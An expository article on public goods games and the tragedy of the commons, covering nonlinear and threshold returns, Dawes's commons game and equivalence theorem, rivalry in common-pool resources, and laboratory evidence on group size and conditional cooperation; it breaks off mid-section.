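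In *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games*, the multiplier changes with the number of contributors. If it changes linearly and its average over the range equals the group size N, players are indifferent when a quarter of the others contribute. Above that point, players do better by contributing if the multiplier is rising and by not contributing if it is falling. Below it, the reverse is true. The point is below one half because, when the multiplier is rising, a new contributor also raises the return on the units already in the pool.

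Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary dynamics in stochastic nonlinear public goods games*, suppose that players cannot know beforehand whether their group will produce synergy or discounting. In one of their cases, groups of five have r = 5.1, with a 40 per cent chance of synergy (w = 1.15) and a 60 per cent chance of discounting (w = 0.85). The expected returns from joining 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 other cooperators are then 1.02, 0.989, 0.982, 0.996 and 1.033. A player does better by cooperating if nobody else does or if everybody else does, and by defecting otherwise. This adds a fifth outcome, in which a population ends with either a mixture or full cooperation, depending on where it starts. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Nonlinear Public Goods Game in Dynamical Environments*, make discounting more likely as cooperation spreads, which in some cases causes the share of cooperators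 to cycle endlessly.

### Thresholds and volunteers

A *threshold public good* is an extreme case of curved returns. Nobody gets anything until T players have contributed, and then every player gets a benefit V, however many more contribute. A player's contribution returns V if exactly T − 1 others contribute, and nothing otherwise.

If V is above 1 and T is at least 2, the equilibria without randomising are those in which either nobody contributes or exactly T players do. The game fails Dawes's first condition, because the player whose contribution completes the threshold earns more by contributing. Abele and Stasser (2005), in *Continuous versus Step-Level Public Good Games*, describe it as a dilemma that contains a coordination game. They argue that the threshold game is a poor model of many real public goods and prefer a tilted S-shaped curve, on which returns are low at first, then higher,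 then low again. Withholding stays dominant on this curve if its steepest part returns less than 1 to the contributor.

When T = 1, a single contributor is enough for everybody, and the game is a *volunteer's dilemma*. For example, several neighbours see a fire and one of them has to call the fire brigade. Each would rather call than let the house burn, but would prefer somebody else to call. Hauert and colleagues' model also reduces to this game when r̂ is above 1 and w falls to zero, since the first cooperator then returns r̂ and the rest add nothing.

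If no player can be singled out to volunteer and all volunteer with the same probability, that probability must leave each player indifferent between volunteering and not. This requires V times the chance that no other player volunteers to equal 1. The chance that nobody volunteers therefore rises with group size. With V = 2, it is 25 per cent in a pair, 40 per cent in a group of four and 46 per cent in a group of ten.

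At the other extreme, when T = N, the good is produced only if everyone contributes. Hauert and colleagues' model approaches this case if w grows very large while r̂ shrinks, so that almost all of the return comes from the last cooperator to join. A threshold between 1 and N does not fit their model for any w, because each additional cooperator adds nothing before the threshold, V at the threshold, and nothing after it.

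Threshold goods, which the group gets in full or not at all, are sometimes called discrete public goods. This term can be confused with discrete contributions, which each player makes in full or not at all. A game can have either feature without the other.

| | Players may give any amount | Players give everything or nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The good grows with the pool | the usual laboratory game | the four-player game with r = 2 |
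| The good appears at a threshold | an appeal to buy a painting, open to gifts of any size | the volunteer's dilemma |

Suppose four players need to contribute a total of 2 to obtain a good worth 0.8 to each of them. If they can give any amount, all four giving 0.5 is an equilibrium, because each gains 0.3 and would lose it by withdrawing. If they must give 1 or nothing, nobody will give 1 for a benefit of 0.8, so the group forgoes a good that is worth 3.2 in total and requires contributions of only 2.

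### What people do with fewer choices

Experiments have compared two options with many, and their results conflict.

Gangadharan and Nikiforakis (2009), in *Does the size of the action set matter for cooperation?*, found that groups of four cooperated more when they had fewer options. Players chose from either two or ten possible contributions in each of twenty rounds. With two options, 24 per cent of choices were to give everything, while with ten, only 12 per cent were to give more than half. The effect appeared only in the early rounds, and pairs showed no effect. The comparison also depends on what counts as cooperation, since a player who gives 40 per cent in the ten-option game counts as uncooperative but could not give that amount in the two-option game.

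Arlegi, Benito-Ostolaza and Osés-Eraso (2020) also looked at the total in *Participation in and provision of public goods*. They divided 128 people into groups of four, gave each person 12 units per round for ten rounds, and set r̂ at 0.5. A quarter of the participants could give any amount from 0 to 12. Some of the others could give only 0, 4, 8 or 12, some only 0, 6 or 12, and the rest only 0 or 12.

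Fewer people contributed when the smallest possible gift was large. Players with three options were 16 percentage points less likely to contribute than players who could give any amount, and players with two options were 24 points less likely. With four options the difference was not significant, probably because players could still give 4. Those who did contribute gave more when they had fewer options, so the pool was about the same size in all four versions. It started near 60 per cent of the maximum and fell to about 30 per cent.

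Arlegi and colleagues suggest that players adapt by randomising. Someone who would have given 7 units out of 12 instead gives all 12 with probability 7/12 and otherwise nothing, which leaves the average unchanged. Randomising this way is equivalent to giving a partial amount only because the returns were linear. But the experiment was too small to establish that the totals were equal. Each version had only eight groups, and the estimated difference between the all-or-nothing and free-choice versions was 0.2 units out of a possible 48, with a standard error of 2.7.

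The effect seems to be the opposite for threshold goods. Arlegi and colleagues cite a 1999 experiment by Cadsby and Maynes in which groups provided a threshold good more easily when people could divide their contributions, as the example of the good worth 0.8 would suggest.

Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in multiplayer dilemmas*, found the largest effect in favour of limiting players to two options. They had 142 people play 21 games each, in groups of two, three, four, six or nine. Players could change their choice at any moment, and each game ended at a random time, after a minute on average. In half of the sessions players could only cooperate or defect, while in the other half they could set a slider anywhere between the two.

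When players could only give everything or nothing, they cooperated 57 per cent of the time in pairs and 13 per cent in groups of nine. Letting them choose amounts in between with a slider reduced cooperation sharply in small groups. The regression estimates imply a gap of about 25 percentage points in pairs and almost none in groups of nine, where cooperation was already rare. These estimates are for the simplest set of payoffs and a game of average length halfway through a session. The researchers had considered that a slider might help players build trust by raising their contributions a little at a time, but too few players were willing to go first.

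Martínez-Martínez and Normann also cite two earlier experiments that had similar results. Lugovskyy and colleagues found more cooperation with two contribution levels than with ten in a public goods game with a known number of rounds. Heuer and Orland found less cooperation in a one-off prisoner's dilemma when each person could split ten decisions between cooperating and defecting.

Camera, Kim and Rojo Arjona (2022), in *Choice Flexibility and Long-Run Cooperation*, got the opposite result among strangers. Their game used pairs instead of a common pool. In each period a computer randomly paired the members of a group of twelve, and one person in each pair could spend up to 6 points to help the other, who received 2.5 points for each point spent. Helpers could spend either 0 or 6 points in one version and any multiple of half a point in another. Cooperation was higher with the finer choice,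 by roughly half in some versions, because fewer people gave no help. When the same people played in fixed pairs, the number of options made no difference.

Whether finer choices helped strangers cooperate also depended on how much small contributions produced. Finer choices did not raise cooperation in a version where spending less than 5 points produced only 1.5 points of benefit per point spent.

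The results may conflict because partial contributions have two effects. They let a cautious person give a little instead of nothing, which seems to have helped among strangers. They also make other people's behaviour harder to read. A pool of 2 in an all-or-nothing game means that exactly two people contributed, but if partial contributions are allowed, it could also mean that four people each gave half. None of these experiments isolates either effect.

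### Matching other people's contributions

Many players of public goods games want to give about as much as the others give on average, but they often can't when everyone must give everything or nothing. In a group of four, the other three players' average contribution can be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and a player can match only 0 or 1.

Suppose four players start with contributions of 1, 1, 1 and 0, and each then gives the average of what the other three gave in the previous round. If they can give any amount, their contributions converge on 0.75 each and the pool stays at 3. If they have to round to 0 or 1, the three contributors see an average of 2/3 and keep giving, while the fourth sees an average of 1 and joins them, so the pool rises to 4. If the players instead start with 1, 0, 0 and 0, their contributions converge on 0.25 each without rounding, but with rounding they all give nothing from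 the next round on.

With two contributors, rounding makes the players swap roles in every round. Each contributor sees an average of 1/3 among the other players and stops, while each non-contributor sees 2/3 and starts. To an observer, the four players would seem to contribute at random.

Players could instead match the others on average by randomising, giving 1 a third of the time when the others average 1/3. But then neither the other players nor the experimenter can tell from a single round whether a player who gives nothing is free-riding or matching the others.

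## Is this the same game as Hardin's tragedy of the commons?

In the games so far, players decide how much to put into a pool, whereas in the *tragedy of the commons* they decide how much to take from a shared resource, such as a pasture or a fishery. The two problems are mathematically identical if each act of taking does the same amount of harm and the harm falls equally on everyone. Air pollution roughly meets these conditions. A pasture does not, and a self-interested herder there sometimes does best by not taking any more.

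### Lloyd's cattle and Hardin's herders

In 1833 the English economist William Forster Lloyd asked why the cattle on common land were "so puny and stunted" and the land itself so bare. A chapter on natural resources from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) quotes his answer. A farmer who adds cattle to his own fully stocked field gains nothing, because they eat what his other animals would have eaten. If he adds them to a common, they take food from everybody's cattle, and his own bear only a small part of the loss.

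Lloyd expected the overstocking to stop at some point. He wrote that a private field and a common each have a "point of saturation" beyond which farmers stop adding animals, but that a common holds more animals when it reaches that point.

In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, the biologist Garrett Hardin (1968) put Lloyd's answer into numbers. He imagined a pasture open to all, where each herder asks what he would gain by adding one more animal. The herder keeps all the money from selling it, so his gain is nearly +1. All the herders share the damage from overgrazing, so his own loss is only a fraction of −1. He therefore adds the animal, then another, and so does every other herder.

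Hardin's version has no point of saturation. Each herder must "increase his herd without limit" until the pasture is ruined. Hardin applied the same reasoning to pollution, where people put something harmful into the commons instead of taking something out. A polluter releases his waste untreated because his share of the harm is smaller than the cost of treating it.

Taken literally, Hardin's numbers do not produce a tragedy. If there are ten herders and the total loss from an extra animal is exactly 1, the herder who adds it gains 1 and loses 0.1, so he is 0.9 better off. The other nine lose 0.1 each, 0.9 in total, so the group loses nothing. Dawes noted that this would merely redistribute wealth. A dilemma requires the total loss to exceed the gain, as Hardin implied by describing the destruction of the pasture. The equivalent condition in the public goods game is that the synergy factor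 r must exceed 1.

### Dawes's commons game

Dawes (1973), in *The Commons Dilemma Game*, turned Hardin's story into a laboratory game. Each of N players either refrains or takes. A player who takes gains d, and the group pays a fine of d + λ, split equally among all N players, so λ (lambda) is the amount by which the harm exceeds the gain. Dawes set λ to 1 in 1973 and let it vary in his 1974 paper.

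A taker pays only 1/N of the fine they cause, so taking is the dominant strategy when d > (d + λ)/N, which Dawes wrote as d > λ/(N − 1).

The game becomes a public goods game if refraining counts as contributing. A player who refrains gives up d and saves the group a fine of d + λ. The multiplier is the group's benefit divided by the player's cost:

r = (d + λ)/d

The reduced synergy factor r̂ is below 1 when d + λ < N × d. Subtracting d from both sides and dividing by N − 1 gives Dawes's condition. Since λ is positive, r is also above 1. The commons game is therefore a dilemma under the same conditions as the linear public goods game.

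In Dawes's example, each of ten players receives $20 for refraining and an extra $100 for taking, and each act of taking costs the group $120. So d is $100, λ is $20, r is 1.2 and r̂ is 0.12. The table gives some of the payoffs.

| Other players who refrain | Payoff from refraining | Payoff from taking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −$88 | $0 |
| 3 | −$52 | $36 |
| 6 | −$16 | $72 |
| 9 | $20 | $108 |

In every row, a player earns $88 more by taking. The $88 is the net cost of contributing in a public goods game, 1 − r̂, multiplied by the $100 at stake. If everybody takes, they each end with nothing instead of $20.

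Dawes kept d and λ fixed as the group grew, so r̂ fell, as in Olson's argument about large groups. With the same gain and fine, a player nets $40 by taking in a group of two, $88 in a group of ten and $98.80 in a group of a hundred. Dawes pointed out that this matters to Hardin and others who study real commons, because people who do harm bear less of it themselves when more people share it.

Pollution fits this game well. Dawes's example was a device that reduces the pollution from a car. A motorist who buys the device pays for cleaner air that everybody breathes, while a motorist who doesn't buy it keeps the money and makes everybody's air a little worse. We can describe the choice as giving or as taking without changing the payoffs.

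### The equivalence theorem

Dawes proved in 1974 that three kinds of game are the same:

- the commons game
- a game in which the payoffs of cooperators and defectors form parallel straight lines when plotted against the number of cooperators
- a game in which each player makes one choice that applies to a separate prisoner's dilemma with every other player, provided that each of these dilemmas is *separable*

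A prisoner's dilemma is separable if a player gains the same amount by defecting whether the other player cooperates or defects. In Dawes's example, the experimenter gives $6 to the other player if you cooperate and $3 to you if you defect. Two cooperators get $6 each and two defectors get $3 each. If only one defects, the defector gets $9 and the cooperator gets nothing. Each player therefore gains $3 by defecting, whatever the other does.

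Henry Hamburger had already proved that the second and third kinds are the same. Each additional partner who cooperates adds the same amount to a player's total, so the payoffs form straight lines. The lines are parallel if the individual dilemmas are separable.

Dawes linked these games to the commons. In the commons game, each extra player who refrains saves every player (d + λ)/N, so both payoff lines rise at that rate, and the defectors' line is always d above the cooperators'. Conversely, two parallel payoff lines define a commons game in which d is the gap between them and λ is the difference between the payoffs for full cooperation and full defection. In the ten-player game, d is $100 and λ is $20.

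That game therefore splits into two-player games, as the four-player game with r = 2 did. A player who refrains gives each of the other nine $12 and bears a total net cost of $88.

The payoffs in the linear public goods game are also parallel straight lines, so the theorem covers it. Dawes added a fourth game, devised by the psychologist David Messick, about workers deciding whether to join a union. A worker pays a fixed cost to join. If the union succeeds, every worker receives a benefit, including those who did not join, and the chance of success equals the fraction of workers who join. Suppose dues are $50 and the benefit is $1,000. In a workforce of ten, joining raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points, which is worth $100 to the worker who joins. In a workforce of fifty it is worth only $20, so a worker who maximises expected income stays out. In the notation of the public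 goods game, r is 20 in both cases, while r̂ is 2 in the small workforce and 0.4 in the large one.

The theorem requires the lines to be straight and parallel. Dawes noted that if they are straight but not parallel, the pairwise prisoner's dilemmas are no longer separable, and that some curved payoffs cannot be split into pairwise games at all.

### Ten bulls on a pasture

Dawes illustrated the commons dilemma with a pasture example that does not fit his own game. Ten owners each keep one bull weighing 1,000 lb. If one owner adds a second bull, all eleven bulls weigh 900 lb. That owner then has 1,800 lb of cattle instead of 1,000 lb, while the total on the pasture drops from 10,000 lb to 9,900 lb.

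Adding this first extra bull matches the commons game. The owner gains a 900 lb animal, the ten existing bulls lose 1,000 lb in total, and the owner bears 100 lb of that loss. So d is 900, λ is 100 and r̂ is 0.11.

What happens next depends on how later bulls affect the other animals. Suppose each added bull takes another 100 lb off every animal and each owner can add only one. If k other owners have already added a bull, an owner who doesn't add one has a single animal weighing 1,000 − 100k lb. An owner who adds one has two animals, each weighing 900 − 100k lb. Adding a bull therefore changes the owner's total weight by 800 − 100k lb.

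| Other owners who have added a bull | Owner's total without adding (lb) | Owner's total after adding (lb) | Change from adding (lb) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,800 | +800 |
| 3 | 700 | 1,200 | +500 |
| 7 | 300 | 400 | +100 |
| 8 | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| 9 | 100 | 0 | −100 |

Adding a bull is not a dominant strategy here, because an owner gains no weight by adding one once eight others have done so. The equilibria have eight or nine added bulls. With eight, every animal weighs 200 lb, so the eight owners with two bulls have 400 lb each and the other two have 200 lb each. With nine, every animal weighs 100 lb.

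The linear game does not fit this pasture because it assumes a constant r̂, and here r̂ depends on how many owners add a second bull. An owner who refrains gives up the second bull's weight but avoids losing 100 lb on the first. If nobody else has added one, the second bull would weigh 900 lb, so the owner gets back 0.11 lb for each pound given up. If seven others have added one, the second bull would weigh 200 lb and the return is 0.5. With eight others, the return is exactly 1. Because the return from refraining rises as more owners add a bull, owners who add one and owners who refrain can coexist, as in the public goods games with discounting.

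Dawes wrote in 1973 that if everyone added bulls, "everyone will end up with nothing". On these assumptions that is correct, since ten added bulls would take 1,000 lb off every animal. But if the other nine had already added bulls, the last owner would not, because doing so would turn a 100 lb bull into two worthless ones. The linear game would also understate the damage from all ten adding, because with d = 900 and λ = 100 each owner would still have 900 lb.

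Every owner still ends up with much less than the original 1,000 lb. The total weight falls from 10,000 lb to 3,600 lb with eight added bulls and to 1,900 lb with nine.

The economist Partha Dasgupta made a related criticism of Hardin in *The Control of Resources* (1982). He argued that herders would not add animals without limit, because animals are expensive to buy and rear. If a second bull costs its owner the equivalent of 500 lb of beef, adding one changes the owner's total by 300 − 100k lb when k others have already done so. Owners therefore stop after three or four have added a bull, and the animals weigh 700 or 600 lb. If a bull costs the equivalent of more than 800 lb, nobody adds one.

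Dasgupta agreed that herders usually keep too many animals on a common, since each ignores the losses that fall on the others. But he pointed out that too many animals do not necessarily ruin a pasture. Whether they do depends on the price of beef or milk compared with the cost of rearing the animals, which Hardin's calculation leaves out.

### Open access and common property

Hardin described a pasture "open to all", but Dawes's pasture belongs to ten owners. Economists call the first *open access*, where anybody may use the resource, and the second *common property*, where a defined group uses it and can keep outsiders out. Locher reports that the economist Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup drew this distinction in 1971, using the Roman legal categories of things that belong to nobody and things that belong to a community. He and Richard Bishop developed it in a 1975 paper, and since then critics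 have accused Hardin of confusing the two.

The FAO chapter illustrates open access with a fishery. Suppose the fish are worth 100 in total, the boats share them equally, and each boat costs 10 to hire. One boat could catch everything and make a profit of 90. But a second boat would also make a profit, so it joins, and so do others until there are ten. Each boat then catches fish worth 10, which only covers its cost. The fleet catches no more than one boat could, and the whole profit has gone on hiring nine unnecessary boats. The chapter also cites a 1994 estimate that Iceland and the European Economic Community could cut their fishing fleets by 40 per cent, and Norway by two thirds, without catching any less.

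In a closed group, each user's best choice depends on what the others do. We can show this by extending the rule in Dawes's pasture example so that each bull weighs 2,000 lb minus 100 lb for every bull on the pasture, and owners can keep any number of bulls at no cost. With two owners, if one keeps 4 bulls, the other does best with 8, but if one keeps 8, the other does best with 6, so neither has a dominant strategy. The chapter uses a similar example of two fishermen to argue that the prisoner's dilemma does not accurately represent the commons.

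If N owners share the pasture, they keep a total of 20N/(N + 1) bulls in equilibrium. The table uses this formula and allows fractions of a bull.

| Number of owners | Bulls on the pasture | Weight of each bull (lb) | Total weight (lb) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 13.3 | 667 | 8,889 |
| 10 | 18.2 | 182 | 3,306 |
| 100 | 19.8 | 20 | 392 |
| no limit | 20 | 0 | 0 |

A single owner keeps the number of bulls that gives the most beef, because all the damage from an extra animal falls on that owner's herd. Overstocking grows with the number of owners, but the total ruin Hardin described happens only when anyone can join and animals cost nothing. If each bull cost the equivalent of 500 lb of beef, the herd would stop growing at 15 bulls, each weighing 500 lb, even with unlimited entry.

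Hayakawa, in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, objects to analysing Hardin's argument as a one-off game with a fixed number of players. On this view, the tragedy comes from the continuing arrival of new users, a process that a single equilibrium doesn't capture. In the table, this process is the movement from one row to the next.

Real groups that own a resource in common can also make rules. Locher points to historical studies of forests, pastures and fisheries that people have shared for centuries without destroying them, and Ostrom (2008), in *Tragedy of the Commons*, notes that users often agree on limits, especially when they can talk to each other.

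### Rivalry

Players in a public goods game get equal shares, but on a pasture an owner's share depends on how many animals they keep. An owner who adds an eleventh bull reduces the total weight of the cattle from 10,000 lb to 9,900 lb, but raises their share of it from one tenth to two elevenths. A pasture is *rivalrous*, unlike street lighting.

*The Role of Rivalry* (Apesteguia and Maier-Rigaud, 2006) argues that rivalry is the fundamental difference between public goods and *common-pool resources* such as fisheries, and that researchers often mistakenly treat the two alike. An earlier version, *The Role of Rivalry. Public Goods versus Common-Pool Resources* (Maier-Rigaud and Apesteguia, 2004), concludes that rivalry prevents a single game-theoretic structure from representing both.

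This does not contradict Dawes's theorem, because Dawes's commons game has no rivalry. Each taker gains a fixed amount d, and everybody pays an equal share of the fine. The harm is like smoke in the air, which reaches everyone and is not used up when someone breathes it. The theorem therefore applies to shared harms of this kind, which economists call *public bads*, but not to a pasture or a fishery, where users compete for shares of a limited amount.

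Apesteguia and Maier-Rigaud tested whether the difference affects behaviour. They had people play a public goods game and a common-pool resource game, both with curved payoffs, so that the group's best outcome and the equilibrium lay between the extremes. The best outcome was the same in both games, but the equilibria differed. In each game, players started fairly close to the group's best outcome and then moved quickly to that game's equilibrium. Players in such games evidently respond to rivalry, so results from a public goods game do not necessarily predict how the same people would use a fishery.

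### Stocks that regrow or collapse

Each round of a public goods game usually starts with the same endowment and multiplier, however little the players contributed in the last round, whereas a lake's fish stock next year depends on how many fish people leave in it this year.

Suppose a lake can hold 100 tonnes of fish, and the stock left at the end of each year grows by half before the next, up to that limit. If people catch 33 tonnes a year, they leave 67, which grows back to 100, so they can go on forever. If they catch 40 tonnes a year, the stock at the start of each year falls from 100 tonnes to 90, 75, 52.5 and then 18.75, and in the fifth year they catch all that is left. Over the five years they catch about 179 tonnes, compared with 165 at the lower rate, but after that they catch nothing.

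A one-round payoff cannot capture the later harm from overfishing, because larger catches look better for five years. Under open access, fishermen may understand the danger and still have no reason to hold back. The FAO chapter explains that someone who leaves a fish in the water cannot count on catching it or its offspring the following year, because another boat may catch them first.

When the Canadian cod fishery collapsed in 1992, for example, the government banned all cod fishing and around 30,000 people in the industry lost their jobs, according to iconomix's *Common pool resources*, a set of economics teaching materials.

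Dasgupta, Mitra and Sorger note in *Harvesting the Commons* that economists have mostly analysed the commons without a time dimension. Their own model concerns a renewable resource that is costly to harvest. Some early experiments did include regrowth. Dawes described games in which players drew points from a pool, and the experimenter then added points depending on how much restraint the players had shown. He treated these games separately from those with fixed linear payoffs because they had no simple mathematical description.

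### Giving to a pool and taking from one

People may behave differently when they give than when they take, even if the payoffs are the same. Gächter, Kölle and Quercia tested this with 704 participants in groups of four (*Reciprocity and the Tragedies of Maintaining and Providing the Commons*, 2017). In the giving version, each player had 20 tokens and could put any number of them into an empty pool. In the taking version, the pool started with 80 tokens and each player could withdraw up to 20. In both versions, each token in the pool at the end paid 0.4 to every member and each token outside it paid 1 to its owner, so r was 1.6 and r̂ was 0.4.

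A player who withdraws w tokens leaves 20 − w in the pool, which has the same effect as contributing 20 − w. Each player earns 32 if all the tokens end up in the pool and 20 if none do. In both versions, a player who cares only about money should leave nothing in the pool. The design isolates the difference between giving and taking, but it includes neither rivalry nor regrowth, so the results do not show how people would treat a shared pasture.

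In both versions, some participants made a single decision, some played 27 rounds in new groups each round, and others played 27 rounds in the same group.

| Setting | Tokens in the pool when players give (out of 80) | Tokens in the pool when players take (out of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| One decision (288 people) | 32.6 | 23.8 |
| New groups each round (256 people), first round | 29.5 | 22.7 |
| Same group throughout (160 people), first round | 41.3 | 27.7 |
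| Same group throughout, average over all rounds | 16.9 | 10.6 |

In every comparison, the pool ended up smaller when players took from it than when they gave to it, although the difference in the second row was only borderline significant. Gächter and colleagues had reason to expect the opposite, because the taking version starts with a full pool and people tend to stick with the status quo. When groups changed each round, contributions in both versions eventually fell to about 5 per cent of the maximum.

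The gap seems to come from a difference in people's willingness to match others. Before the main game, participants stated how much they would give or take for each possible average among the other three. In the giving version, 64 per cent cooperated more when the others did, compared with 42 per cent in the taking version. Seventeen per cent would always free-ride when giving, and 28 per cent when taking.

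Some earlier studies found more cooperation in giving games, some in taking games, and others no difference. Gächter and colleagues used their participants' stated attitudes and beliefs to simulate 1,000 experiments, and cooperation was lower in the taking version in 70 per cent of them. Many individual experiments would therefore not show a real difference of this size, which may explain why the earlier results differed. In a further experiment with 172 people, the gap disappeared when players could pay to reduce each other's earnings, with the pool averaging about 44 tokens in the giving version and 43 in the taking version.

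The main finding also held in a more varied group of people. Gächter, Kölle and Quercia (2022), in *Preferences and perceptions in Provision and Maintenance public goods*, repeated the one-decision experiment online with about 700 Americans. The pool ended up with 52 per cent of the tokens when participants gave to it and 39 per cent when they took from it.

The researchers also asked 586 other people how kind or unkind they considered different contributions. People rated putting 10 or 20 tokens into the pool as kinder than leaving the same number there, and contributing nothing as less kind than withdrawing everything. Since people often repay kindness with kindness and unkindness with unkindness, these stronger reactions could explain why more players matched each other's contributions in the version where they put tokens into the pool.

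Another possibility is that people misunderstand the two versions in different ways. Before the game, Gächter and colleagues asked 696 students questions about the payoffs and paid them for correct answers. One question asked how much a player who wanted to earn as much as possible should contribute if the other three contributed everything. The correct answer is nothing, and 94 per cent of students in the taking version gave it, compared with 86 per cent in the giving version. Misunderstanding was somewhat more common in the giving version, where cooperation was higher, but when the researchers allowed for this, players in that version were still more likely to match others' contributions.

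## Do people follow the dominant strategy on either side of one?

In the linear game, a self-interested player gives nothing when the reduced synergy factor r̂ is below 1 and everything when it is above 1. Players in laboratory experiments don't reliably do either. When r̂ is below 1, they usually start by giving 30 to 50 per cent of their money and give less in later rounds. When it is above 1, they give much more, but many still keep some of their money.

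### Giving when it costs money

*Linear Public Goods Experiments* (Zelmer, 2003) pooled 27 studies with 711 groups of players. The average contribution was 37.7 per cent of the endowment, according to *Aging and wisdom* (Lim and Yu, 2015), a review of how economic decisions change with age. A few of the pooled groups may have played with r̂ above 1, because one of the 27 studies tested values on both sides of 1.

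Giving declines over the rounds of a game, which the average does not show. In *The Logic of Collective Action Revisited*, Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues had groups of eight play ten rounds with r̂ at 0.25. Players gave 42 per cent of their endowment in the first round and 13 per cent in the last. A comparison of 237 games, cited by Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), found an average fall of 2.4 percentage points per round.

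Players differ widely in how much they give. In the groups of 100 that Isaac and colleagues ran, between 35 and 40 per cent of players gave nothing in the tenth round, while 15 to 20 per cent still gave everything. Many of those zeros came from players who didn't log in. Each round lasted several days, and the software entered a zero for anyone who failed to log in, as 35 to 45 per cent of the group did in the later rounds. The average contribution was still 30 to 40 per cent of tokens, so the players who did log in must have given roughly half of theirs or more. Some players also switched between high and low contributions from one round to the next, perhaps to signal to the others.

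### Does giving depend on the return or on the size of the group?

A self-interested player gives nothing when r̂ is below 1, whatever the group size, but real players respond to differences in r̂ and group size. Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, separated the two influences by testing two group sizes at each of two returns. The table shows the multiplier r that each combination requires.

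| | r̂ = 0.30 | r̂ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of 4 | r = 1.2 | r = 3 |
| Groups of 10 | r = 3 | r = 7.5 |

Players gave more when r̂ was higher. Groups of four and ten with the same r̂ did not reliably differ in how much they gave, though if anything the groups of ten gave more. Larger groups gave less when their size also lowered r̂. With r = 3, for example, r̂ is 0.75 in a group of four but 0.30 in a group of ten, because the pool is shared among more people.

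Players may give more when r̂ is higher because they weigh the cost of giving against something else they value. A contributed unit costs its owner a net 0.70 when r̂ is 0.30 and only 0.25 when r̂ is 0.75. Another possible explanation is that players are slow to notice their losses, since small losses are harder to notice than large ones.

With r̂ at 0.30, Isaac and colleagues found that groups of 40 and 100 gave more than groups of 4 and 10, the opposite of what Olson's argument about large groups would suggest. With r̂ at 0.75, group size made no difference. In the large groups, giving no longer depended on whether r̂ was 0.30 or 0.75, but it fell sharply when the researchers cut r̂ to 0.03 in groups of 40.

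Weimann and colleagues tested Olson's claim in large groups with tiny returns, where it should hold best. They recruited 2,840 people and linked four German laboratories over the internet so that up to 100 could play together. Each player received €1.20 per round for ten rounds.

| Group size | r̂ | r | r̂ − 1/N | Given in round 1 | Given in round 10 | Average, all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
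| 60 | 0.02 | 1.2 | 0.003 | 26% | 3% | 11% |
| 100 | 0.02 | 2 | 0.010 | 32% | 4% | 13% |
| 60 | 0.04 | 2.4 | 0.023 | 36% | 8% | 20% |
| 100 | 0.04 | 4 | 0.030 | 39% | 8% | 23% |
| 8 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.125 | 42% | 13% | 27% |

A group of 100 with r̂ at 0.04 gave almost as much as a group of eight with r̂ at 0.25. The researchers conclude that large groups can provide a public good even when each contribution has a barely noticeable effect. But in the two groups with r̂ at 0.02, people had almost stopped giving by the tenth round, which is closer to Olson's prediction than the averages are.

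Doubling r̂ from 0.02 to 0.04 nearly doubled average giving, although it lowered the net cost of a contributed unit only from 0.98 to 0.96. Players can hardly have been responding to that saving. Weimann and colleagues propose that they respond to how obvious it is that the group gains from cooperating. They measure this by the difference between r̂ and 1/N, the return at which cooperation stops benefiting the group. The difference equals (r − 1)/N, the group's net gain from one contributed unit divided by the number of members. In the table, giving rises with this difference in every row. In a second series of experiments, with other combinations of group size and return, the difference predicted giving better than earlier explanations did.

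Two later experiments fit this pattern less well. In *Conducting large, repeated, multi-game economic experiments using mobile platforms*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned students to groups of 10 or 100 with r̂ at 0.3, first in person with 633 participants and a year later online with 585. Average giving was the same in both group sizes, although each contributed unit became 3 units in the small groups and 30 in the large ones. The large groups had more people who consistently gave a lot, and the small groups had more free-riders.

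Li and colleagues suggest that the earlier gap between large and small groups arose because Isaac and colleagues paid most of their players in course credit. This is doubtful, because Isaac and colleagues also ran three groups of 40 for cash, and these gave even more than the groups playing for credit.

The largest test is by Pereda, Tamarit and colleagues (2019), in *Large scale and information effects on cooperation in public good games*. In one group of 1,000 people and another of 100, each person made one decision a day for two weeks. The multiplier was 10 in both, so r̂ was 0.01 in the large group and 0.1 in the small one. The two groups' average contributions were indistinguishable. They started near 47 per cent, rose slightly for about three days and then declined more slowly than they usually do in a laboratory.

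This result contradicts both the idea that people respond to r̂ alone and the measure that Weimann and colleagues propose, since r̂ and that measure were both about ten times smaller in the large group. But it compares only two groups. Random samples of 100 from the large group behaved like the separate group of 100, but the people in those samples had all played in the same game and seen the same averages.

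In small groups, people reliably give more when r̂ is higher, and Zelmer's pooled results also show this effect. The evidence for an effect of group size is weaker. According to Li and colleagues, Zelmer found no significant effect of group size, and when single experiments do find one, its direction depends on r̂. In one experiment they cite, groups of eight gave more than groups of four when r̂ was 0.30 and less when it was 0.75. In very large groups, r̂ can be close to zero while the group still gains a great deal, and contributions there seem to depend on the group's gain as well as the contributor's cost.

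### Conditional cooperators or confused learners?

There are two competing explanations for why people give and then stop. One is that many players are *conditional cooperators*, who want to give about as much as others do. They start out optimistic, then cut back when they discover that some people give less. The other is that many players are what Burton-Chellew and Guérin call *confused learners*, who want as much money as possible but don't see at first that giving loses them money. They give less as they learn how the game works.

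One free-rider is enough to start the decline among conditional cooperators. Suppose three players each give 1 in the first round and then always give the average of what the other three gave in the previous round, while the fourth player never gives anything. The three give 2/3 in the second round, 4/9 in the third and 8/27 in the fourth. The pool falls from 3 to 2, then 1.33, then 0.89, even though all four players understand the game.

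Confused learners would also give less over time, but slowly, because their earnings are a noisy signal of which contribution is best. With r̂ at 0.4, a player who gives one unit less gains 0.6. But if two of the other players also give one unit less, the player loses 0.8 from their cuts. The player's earnings then fall by 0.2 overall, which hides the benefit of giving less.

Most experiments can't distinguish the two explanations, because after each round players learn both what the others gave and what they earned themselves. When the others give less, a player also earns less, so a player who then cuts back could be reacting to either.

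Burton-Chellew and Guérin separated the two kinds of information. They had 616 people at the University of Lausanne play nine rounds in fixed groups of four, with 20 units per round, r at 1.6 and r̂ at 0.4. The groups had the same instructions and differed only in what they saw after each round.

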